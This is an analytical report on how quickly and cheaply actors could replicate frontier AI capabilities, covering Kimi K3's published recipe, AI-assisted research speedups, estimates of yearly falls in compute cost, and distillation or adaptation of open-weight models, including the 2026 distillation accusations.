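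Keeping thousands of chips busy is another skill that is hard to learn from papers. K3's weights would fit on about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and methods for dividing a model of that size among chips have been public for years. 腾讯科技 explains that efficiency is the difficult part, because chips spend more time waiting for each other as their number grows.

Small design choices can make a large difference in computing speed. Most of K3's attention layers keep a fixed-size memory that fades as the model reads. In an earlier version, part of that memory could fade almost to zero in one step, which risked producing numbers too large for the chip's 16-bit format, so some of the work had to run on slower circuits. Moonshot limited how much the memory can fade in one step, which let all of that work run on the fast matrix units. On an H100, these units do about 990 trillion operations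 a second, compared with 67 trillion on the general-purpose ones, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

A follower can make up for some missing know-how by using more compute. Moonshot says K3's methods are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. K3's pretraining run cost perhaps $15 million to $40 million by the earlier estimate, so a team that knew only K2's methods might have to spend $38 million to $100 million for the same result. The extra expense would be a nuisance for a large company but not stop it.

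Data mixtures are harder to replace in this way. A developer has to decide how much code, mathematics, scientific writing and ordinary web text to include, and in what order. Leading developers rarely publish the proportions, so a follower has to find good ones through its own experiments.

### How know-how spreads

Hiring is the most direct way to obtain unwritten knowledge, which partly explains the size of the pay offers. Technical reports and open code spread the rest, often quickly. Kimi K3 uses DeepSeek's method for compressing attention memory. It also improves on DeepSeek's way of balancing work among a model's experts, which are sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* traces these and other borrowed methods, and argues that the next team to use K3's attention method will have much less work.

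Later models support this. *Youtu-VL 2.0*, which appeared in November 2026, about four months after Moonshot published its report, describes a model with the same attention method and a similar balancing method. The model has 32 billion weights, about a hundredth of K3's size, so it shows that the ideas spread but not that its developers could train at K3's scale. A South Korean team built a larger model, A.X K2, with 688 billion weights, for a government programme. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the team took its attention design from DeepSeek and chose the number of attention heads partly based on Moonshot's published observations.

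### The published recipe for Kimi K3

K3 is a good test of how much of a model's recipe a developer will publish, because it has nearly three trillion weights and a 47-page technical report. Moonshot described the model's design in full, including its 93 layers. Nearly every layer has 896 experts, 16 of which process each token. The table covers the rest of the recipe.

| Part of the recipe | Published | Left out |
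|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Optimizer, learning-rate schedule and four stages with progressively longer texts | Total number of training tokens |
| Data | How Moonshot collected it | The datasets |
| Hardware | How the chips divide the work and communicate | Number and type of chips, total chip-hours |
| Software | Attention code, communication library, sandbox system | The full training pipeline |
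| Post-training | Nine specialised teacher models, then distillation into one | The reward models |

Missing hardware figures matter least, because a replicator will use its own cluster and can work out how long the run will take. The number of training tokens matters more, since too few would leave some of the model's capacity unused and too many would waste money. An experienced team could make a reasonable guess and check it with smaller runs. Moonshot did give the token total for K2, so it has become more guarded about this figure.

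Data is the largest gap. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* concludes that, without the datasets, nobody could reproduce the training pipeline from scratch. A replicator needs data of similar quality, though not an exact copy, and it can't learn from a description of the method which of its own filtering decisions are bad.

腾讯科技 is more optimistic about replication. It argues that there is now a concrete, reusable recipe for a model of this size, and notes that Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion weights, within days of K3's launch. But Alibaba must have trained its model before it could read Moonshot's report. The timing shows that two experienced, well-funded Chinese teams already had the know-how, and is only weak evidence that a new team could build such a model from the report alone.

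### How much expertise AI now supplies

AI can now do much of the work that used to require experienced engineers. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI had quadrupled their output, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

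Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calculated that an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes the code is no worse or wordier than before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his result.

Some of the gains are in skills that a follower lacks. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23 percent of a performance gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 percent of it using $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem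 and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic says people are still better than AI at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. A new team is likely to be weakest at these judgements.

#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they estimate that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

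Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models are improving at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is uncertain and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

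Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that share. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute to test their ideas, and that AI's share falls below half once this extra compute is counted. If he is right, a team with the same AI tools but a fixed supply of chips would gain much less than Anthropic has.

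Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its unpublished know-how is still valuable to competitors, even though they can buy access to Claude.

### What an outsider gains

The assessment concerns a company with enormous computing resources, its own unreleased models and an experienced staff. Outsiders can use only released models, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these are rapidly improving in the abilities that matter for AI research, and that those abilities are getting harder to measure. Some of these models have downloadable weights. In one of Moonshot's own tests, K3 cut the running time of a central piece of DeepSeek's attention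 code by 55 percent.

Evidence on how much faster such tools make people outside Anthropic is weaker. Respondents to a survey METR (2026) published in May reported a median increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, but METR gave reasons to suspect exaggeration. A controlled study could have resolved this, but many developers now refuse to take part in experiments that require working without AI, so METR (2026) concluded in February that the speedup it had measured was probably too low.

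Tadepalli's argument uses a simple model, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on research labour and research compute:

speed of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes work done by AI. Suppose a leader has 30 times a follower's research compute and the two have equally good staff. The leader then progresses 30^0.45 ≈ 4.6 times as fast as the follower. If AI quadruples the effective labour of both, each speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1, so the leader is still 4.6 times as fast.

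Now suppose that AI only doubles the follower's labour, because the follower has weaker models and can afford to run fewer agents. The leader is then 6.8 times as fast as the follower. But the follower also progresses about 1.5 times as fast as before, so a research programme that would have taken it 24 months takes about 16. AI has widened the gap, but the follower will reach the leader's current capability sooner.

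This matters for withholding weights because someone worried about a particular dangerous capability cares about the 16 months. The model is crude and omits the time taken by the final training run, which AI assistance shortens only if it makes training more efficient. But it reasonably assumes that leaders get more help from AI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled roughly every month. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the companies also have stronger unreleased models.

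### Whether money can replace talent

Those who consider talent the scarcest input can point to Meta, which offered one researcher $250 million even though it had plenty of chips. They can also cite Anthropic's redactions and the possibility that even Anthropic needed a year longer than OpenAI to get similar gains from reinforcement learning. On this view, a government that bought 50,000 chips and hired 150 capable programmers would still go through several expensive failures.

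Others argue that a few hundred good engineers, published reports and AI assistance are now enough to replicate a frontier model, provided there is money for compute. Anthropic argues that large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources". If so, AI makes expertise less of a barrier but compute more important, since compute determines how many experiments and AI agents a team can run.

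The second view is probably closer to the truth for a capability that open developers have already reached and described, but it is much less convincing for a new closed model whose methods are secret. A lack of know-how enters the estimate mostly as extra experiments and failed runs. A team with experienced staff and a published recipe might reasonably assume three times the cost of the final run, while a new team trying to match a secretive developer should assume ten times or more, even with AI assistance.

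## Projecting how fast the cost of a capability falls

The prices given so far are for late 2026, and an actor that cannot afford a replication now may be able to afford one later. How long it must wait depends mostly on how fast the cost falls. Estimates range from less than a factor of 2 per year to a factor of about 60.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the fall in cost into two parts. Hardware price performance (f_h) determines how many FLOP a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency (f_a) determines how much performance those FLOP produce. If an actor spends i dollars on training compute, the model's performance p is:

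p = f_a(f_h(i))

Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. The paper's separate figures for chips and algorithms imply a similar rate. Chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months, which together reduce the cost by a factor of about 3.6 each year.

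As a given level of performance gets cheaper, more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance, so the richest actors can reach levels that nobody could reach before.

The paper illustrates the two effects with an imaginary "Capability X" and three kinds of actor: large investors who advance the frontier, secondary actors with moderate budgets, and individuals or small groups. At the start, nobody can afford to train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, large investors can afford it first, then secondary actors, and finally individuals. By then, the other two groups can train much better models.

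The illustration has no numbers, so suppose Capability X costs $1 billion at the start and its cost falls to a sixth each year. Suppose also that the large investor has a fixed budget of $200 million, the secondary actor $10 million and the individual $100,000. The large investor can afford the capability after 0.9 years, the secondary actor after 2.6 years and the individual after 5.1 years. By then, the large investor's $200 million buys what would have cost $2 trillion at the start.

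People who think withholding is futile can cite this model, since even the individual eventually gets Capability X. Those who favour withholding can reply that the large investor gets it 4.2 years earlier, and that publishing the weights would give up most of that time. Pilz and colleagues accept both points. They want governments to oversee large investors, who will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first, and to use the time before those capabilities spread to prepare for them.

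The illustration assumes that budgets stay constant, which has not been true of the leaders. With fixed budgets, the delay between two actors is:

delay in years = ln(larger budget / smaller budget) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

With a budget of $200 million for the leader and $10 million for the follower, the delay is 1.7 years. The cost of record training runs has roughly doubled every year since GPT-4. If the leader's spending doubles every year and the follower's budget stays the same, the delay for new capabilities grows by four to five months each year. The follower's cost of matching a capability the leader has already reached still falls as fast as before.

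### Progress at the frontier and catch-up progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. If one developer first reaches a capability with 10^26 FLOP and another reaches it a year later with 10^25, catch-up progress was tenfold that year. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best methods, measured by how much less compute the newest methods need at the frontier than the previous ones. It is harder to measure because developers rarely repeat a frontier run with old methods for comparison.

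Replicating a model is a form of catch-up, but much of the research was designed to measure something closer to frontier progress. Catch-up can be faster than frontier progress because followers can learn from newer models and because the model they are trying to match may have been trained with more compute than it needed.

The compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell by 97.7 percent by 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year, according to an early estimate cited by Pilz and colleagues. For language models, the best-known estimate is a factor of about 3 a year, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That estimate covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023, before most of the growth in reinforcement learning.

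Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate of algorithmic progress had reached about 4 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, suggests that his figure may count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, utilization drops from 60 to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and engineers then restore it to 60 percent. They might record a 1.5-fold improvement, although each chip does no more useful work than before the expansion. The post is by someone who has no experience training language models and admits to being confused by Amodei's number, but the warning is useful for a cost estimate. The formula for the final run already includes utilization and chip speed, so a projection of algorithmic efficiency should include only savings in FLOP.

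#### The estimate of six times a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate from benchmark scores. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale, an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that each model's capability depends on its training compute and the quality of its methods:

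capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods, including the data. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models of the same generation share methods and data but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 to the score. For comparison, GPT-5 scores 1.05 more than GPT-4.

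Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The Llama 2 models alone give a rate of 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20×. The full range across the three generations is 1× to 50×. When Ho and colleagues instead tracked the models with the best methods for their time, whether or not they were the most capable, the central estimate rose to 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

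The estimate of 6 times a year excludes distilled models because part of the compute behind such a model went into training its teacher. This makes sense for measuring progress in methods, but a replicator that can use a teacher someone else has paid for may do better than that.

#### The argument for 16 to 60 times a year

The MIRI article measures catch-up more directly. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the author identified the models released from 2023 to 2025 that had reached the score with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them. The median across the scores was a 16-fold fall per year in the compute needed. An average weighted toward the scores the author trusted most gave a 57-fold fall per year.

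A critic objected that the result depended on inefficient models. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weaker methods, so it was easy for later models to match them with less. For example, Grok 3 was the first model to reach one score level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much lower estimated compute, a difference too large to reflect one week of progress.

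When the author reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still considered the method unreliable because the rates at different score levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000 times a year. Ho and colleagues had tried much the same method in an appendix and also thought it unreliable. Their results ranged from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

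Other problems with the method push the estimate up. Developers have had more time to train later models for the benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into the training data. Many later models also reason at length before answering, which moves some of the compute from training to use. The author's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. The author and the critic disagreed less than their argument suggests. The author forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall 20-fold in a year, and the critic forecast about 13-fold.

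### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

A new method may save a much larger share of compute in a large training run than in a small one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which splitting a model into experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

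Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured progress up to 2023 came from changes that become more valuable as training runs grow. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, two of the changes they studied fit this pattern. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, and in 2022 they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Five smaller changes they examined together improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5.

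Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. A study that compares models over those years will then find a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if nobody invented anything after 2018. Davidson thinks this distortion is small for AI companies that measure their progress every few months, because their training runs grow little between measurements. It could be much larger for a replicator trying to match a 10^26 FLOP model with a run a tenth or a hundredth of the size.

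Small-scale experiments do show slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) asked how much of the improvement since 2019 came from better data. They took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, which costs about $16 at the earlier prices, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44 times over six years, or 1.9 times a year.

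All of these recipes and datasets were public, so any replicator could have made the same gains. But Patel and Han think their experiment understates the value of better model designs, which mainly made much larger runs possible by keeping training stable and memory use manageable. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. If they are right on both points, neither of their numbers is a good guide to a frontier-scale replication.

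OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat, a small open project, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that better data accounts for 8-fold of the total 600-fold reduction, hardware for 6-fold, better learning methods for 5-fold and software optimisation for 2.5-fold.

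### Evidence from late 2026

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His disclosure that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP fits this claim. GPT-4 was the first model to use more than 10^25 FLOP, in 2023, so these Claude models used less than ten times as much compute as GPT-4. In the fit by Ho and colleagues, ten times the compute explains only 0.39 of the 1.05 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the record-setting Claude models of 2026 are well ahead of GPT-5.

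Anthropic had supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation in California, but IT之家 reports that since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25, because the higher threshold could miss capable models. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, it falls tenfold in about 15 months, so a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly.

It is less clear whether algorithmic progress is speeding up. Cotra and Denain measured a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, but this could come from better methods or from larger runs, and a replicator benefits only from better methods.

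gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the simplest explanation is a backlog. OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and had plenty of unused compute to grow into. On this account, the sudden drop in loss would be mostly a one-off and shouldn't be projected forward.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that a METR research note of 5 December offers a possible reason why capability scores have not sped up to match. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so an improvement in loss need not produce an equal improvement in capability scores.

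Progress may well accelerate later. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of AI-assisted breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. Whether followers benefit will depend on how quickly those methods spread.

For a replicator that trains from scratch with public methods, it seems most reasonable to assume that the cost of a capability falls by a factor of 3 to 6 a year. Moonshot's claimed 2.5-fold gain in the year between K2 and K3 is just below this range. A factor of 16 or more a year is plausible for a replicator that can also learn from the outputs of newer models.

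### Years until a capability is affordable

The time until an actor can afford a capability is:

years = ln(cost today / actor's budget) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

The table applies this to the 10^26 FLOP run from the earlier example, which costs $160 million today, with chip prices held constant.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years until $10 million | Years until $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.5 | 4.6 |
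| 6 times | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 16 times | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 60 times | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The cost has to fall 16-fold to reach $10 million. Starting from December 2026, it would reach that level in mid-2029 if it falls 3-fold a year, or in mid-2028 if it falls 6-fold a year. A $10 million run would need about 2,300 H100s for 90 days, and a $1 million run about 230. An actor that has to buy its chips would pay about $93 million for the larger cluster and $9 million for the smaller one.

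These dates cover only the final run. If experiments bring the total research compute to three times the cost of the final run, the wait is a year longer if costs fall threefold a year, and seven months longer if they fall sixfold. Data and staff don't get cheaper at the same rate. The lean data budget was $13 million, and a team of 150 costs about $50 million a year. By the time the final run costs $10 million, compute may no longer be the largest expense.

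Most of the efficiency estimates rest largely on pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning may now account for half of the training cost, and there is much less evidence on how fast that part of the cost is falling.

#### Secret methods and chip prices

The table below gives the number of years under different assumptions, for the same $160 million run.

| Assumption | To $10 million at 3 times a year | To $10 million at 6 times | To $1 million at 3 times | To $1 million at 6 times |
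|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public methods need three times the compute | 3.5 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| The same chip-hour costs 20% more each year | 3.0 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 3.2 |

Secrecy matters because a replicator can use only methods it knows. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. They expected unpublished advances to spread only through leaks, departing employees or other teams making the same discovery. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that leading companies still guard such advances closely.

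The table assumes that secrecy gives the leader a fixed threefold advantage. If the leader instead improves sixfold a year and publishes only enough for others to improve threefold, the gap doubles every year. Projections for a replicator should then use the slower rate, because the leader's rate would understate how long the barrier lasts.

If chips keep improving at Epoch AI's rate of 49 percent a year, the wait would be about a quarter shorter when the cost otherwise falls by a factor of 3 a year. The reduction would be smaller at a factor of 6. Only actors that can buy the newest chips would benefit. Demand can also push prices up, as it did for Anthropic's short-term compute in 2026. But a permanent doubling in the price of a chip-hour would add only about five months to the wait at a factor of 6, or seven to eight months at a factor of 3.

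#### Gains that need scale

When efficiency gains depend on the scale of training, they make the most difference to actors with the smallest budgets. Suppose training methods become 6 times more efficient each year for runs above 10^25 FLOP, but only 3 times more efficient for smaller runs. At today's prices, 10^25 FLOP costs $16 million. An actor with $20 million can train above the threshold and has to wait about 14 months to match the 10^26 FLOP model, while an actor with $10 million has to train below it and wait two and a half years.

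In reality, the benefit would fade gradually as runs get smaller. But the example shows why a rate measured on large models should not be extended without limit to a university laboratory or a small criminal group. If the cost fell by a factor of 6 each year, the example run would cost less than $1,000 in under seven years, and nobody has shown that such a small run could produce the same capability.

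### Absolute and relative danger

The best models keep improving while the cost of a fixed capability falls. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. An actor that reaches today's frontier in 2029 will therefore face defenders with much better models, and whether those models can protect anyone matters a great deal.

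Some dangers depend on what defenders can do. An attacker's model that finds flaws in software is less useful if defenders have already run a stronger model on the same software and fixed the flaws it found. Suppose the attacker can spend $1 million, the defender's supplier can spend $160 million, and the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 6 each year. If neither budget changes, the attacker stays 2.8 years behind. At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues measured after April 2024, that lag is nearly 2 points on their scale, almost twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

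Other dangers depend more on a model's absolute capability than on how it compares with the frontier. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it may cause a disaster even when other people have better models. Pilz and colleagues note that a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Other defences, such as vaccines, screening of DNA orders and better ventilation, therefore need to be in place before a malicious actor can afford such a capability. Later progress at the frontier helps only if it speeds up those defences.

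The projections above are for capabilities that need a large general-purpose model, but cost may offer little protection from specialised biological models. AlphaFold, a protein-structure predictor that Pilz and colleagues use as an example, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, or $160 at the example's prices.

A relative danger can also become more like an absolute one. If better performance stops making models more useful for a task, followers catch up and the leader loses its advantage in quality. The leader could still run many more copies, which would help it search a large amount of software for flaws but would help much less against a weapon that needs to work only once.

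A better model also protects only those who use it. A hospital that takes two years to install a software update is exposed to an attacker whose model is two years behind the frontier. For software flaws, withholding weights therefore helps most when the developer gives defenders early access and they fix their systems before the capability becomes cheap.

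## Checking for cheaper routes: distillation and published weights

The cost of training from scratch overstates the barrier to a capability if an actor can get that capability more cheaply. Two routes avoid most of that cost by relying on training that another developer has already paid for. One is distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The other is downloading an open-weight model and training it further on the relevant task.

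### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gave to every possible next token. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal all those probabilities, so competitors use the teacher's text instead. A competitor collects prompts, sends them to the teacher and discards bad answers, such as code that fails its tests. It then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token, as in pretraining. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write tasks for reinforcement learning.

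Distillation is cheap because the teacher model's developer has already paid for the trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a problem dozens of times before it finds a good solution. The student model trains only on the finished solutions, so its developer avoids the slow work of generating attempts.

DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 on text generated by its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training data at 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Buying that much text from a closed model at $15 per million tokens would cost $60,000. Training a 32-billion-weight model on one pass through the data takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, or $1,200 at the compute prices given earlier. Neither figure includes the cost of pretraining Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already paid.

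The table gives the results on competition mathematics (AIME and the easier MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
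| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 47 percent on GPQA and 36 percent on AIME, so testing it only on MATH would overstate how much distillation had copied. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small "mini" models often do worse than the originals at recalling facts, and would be surprised if a student a hundredth of its teacher's size could match the teacher across a broad range of tasks.

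#### What transfers well and badly

Written reasoning is the most useful part of a teacher model's output for training a student model. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on answers from three commercial models. With the reasoning included, the student's score on primary-school word problems rose from 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on only the questions and final answers raised it to 3 percent. On the harder MATH problems, the student scored 12 to 16 percent with the reasoning and 11 percent without it, so most of the teachers' skill at hard problems did not transfer.

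A student model that is already capable may gain nothing from distillation. In *DistillGuard* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 68.4 percent on a set of MATH problems before distillation from a newer Qwen model twice its size, and 67.8 percent afterwards. When the training data left out the reasoning, the score fell to 31.4 percent. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that distillation usually helped but made students worse at some tasks.

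These are small models, and a large developer would choose its data more carefully. But the difficulty also arises at larger scale. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. A follower therefore has to experiment with teachers and data mixtures, and the estimate should include the cost of those experiments.

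### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms of service to train on Claude's outputs. It counted over 16 million exchanges, attributing over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers mainly targeted Claude's agentic reasoning, tool use and programming. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

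Anthropic concluded that the rapid advances of these companies "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and that people wrongly take those advances as evidence that export controls on chips don't work.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies in an advisory of 8 September, and that Anthropic has attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. Later in September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

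*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes a reply from Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the Chinese government warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

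In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, while a comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but doubts that it was a crucial factor in what the Chinese models can do.

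At $15 per million tokens, 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost between $2 million and $6 million, while MiniMax alone spent $141 million on research compute in a year. Buying outputs also lets a company that cannot get enough chips make use of a competitor's. Guyot (2026) concludes in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* that this reduces some costs but does not remove the shortage of computing power.

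### How much distillation saves

None of the accusers has published a measurement of how much of a follower's capability came from distillation. Testing this directly would mean training the same large model twice, once with the teacher's outputs and once without, which only a developer could afford.

The most useful estimate comes from Epoch AI, which weakly concludes from indirect evidence that distillation could let a follower get close to broad frontier capability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. Epoch AI's evidence includes Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in that case. The evidence also includes OpenAI's mini models, which may have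 several times fewer weights than the models they were distilled from. Human judges still preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

If distillation cut compute threefold, the $720 million of research compute in the earlier example would fall to $240 million. That would help a large company a great deal but would hardly help a small group. The estimate should not also use the 16-fold yearly fall in cost discussed earlier, because that rate already reflects followers learning from newer models.

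Reinforcement learning limits how much distillation can save. Lambert explains in Interconnects that a model in this stage has to learn from its own attempts. A teacher's answers can give the student a good start, particularly in a new subject, but the follower still has to run the rest of the stage. Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that frontier outputs are useful for starting a model's reasoning, but argues that losing them would not greatly slow the Chinese laboratories. ByteDance provides a partial test. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) says the company's founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. But ByteDance is far richer than MiniMax, so its experience doesn't show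 how a start-up would have managed without distillation.

### What it costs to adapt published weights

Someone who adapts a finished open-weight model to a specialist task pays only for further training on examples or environments from that subject. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run for R1, an early example, cost only $294,000.

The table compares the compute cost of several routes. The first three rows assume that total research compute is three times the compute used in the final training run. The last row uses a budget that OpenAI assumed in a study described below.

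| Route | Compute cost |
|---|---|
| Train from scratch with known methods | $720 million |
| Train from scratch with distillation, if it saves a factor of three | $240 million |
| Start from a published base model and do all the post-training | $340 million |
| Adapt a finished open-weight model to one subject | $1 million to $10 million |

The last route costs between 1/720 and 1/72 as much as the first, but it produces only a specialist model, with roughly the same general ability as the model it started from.

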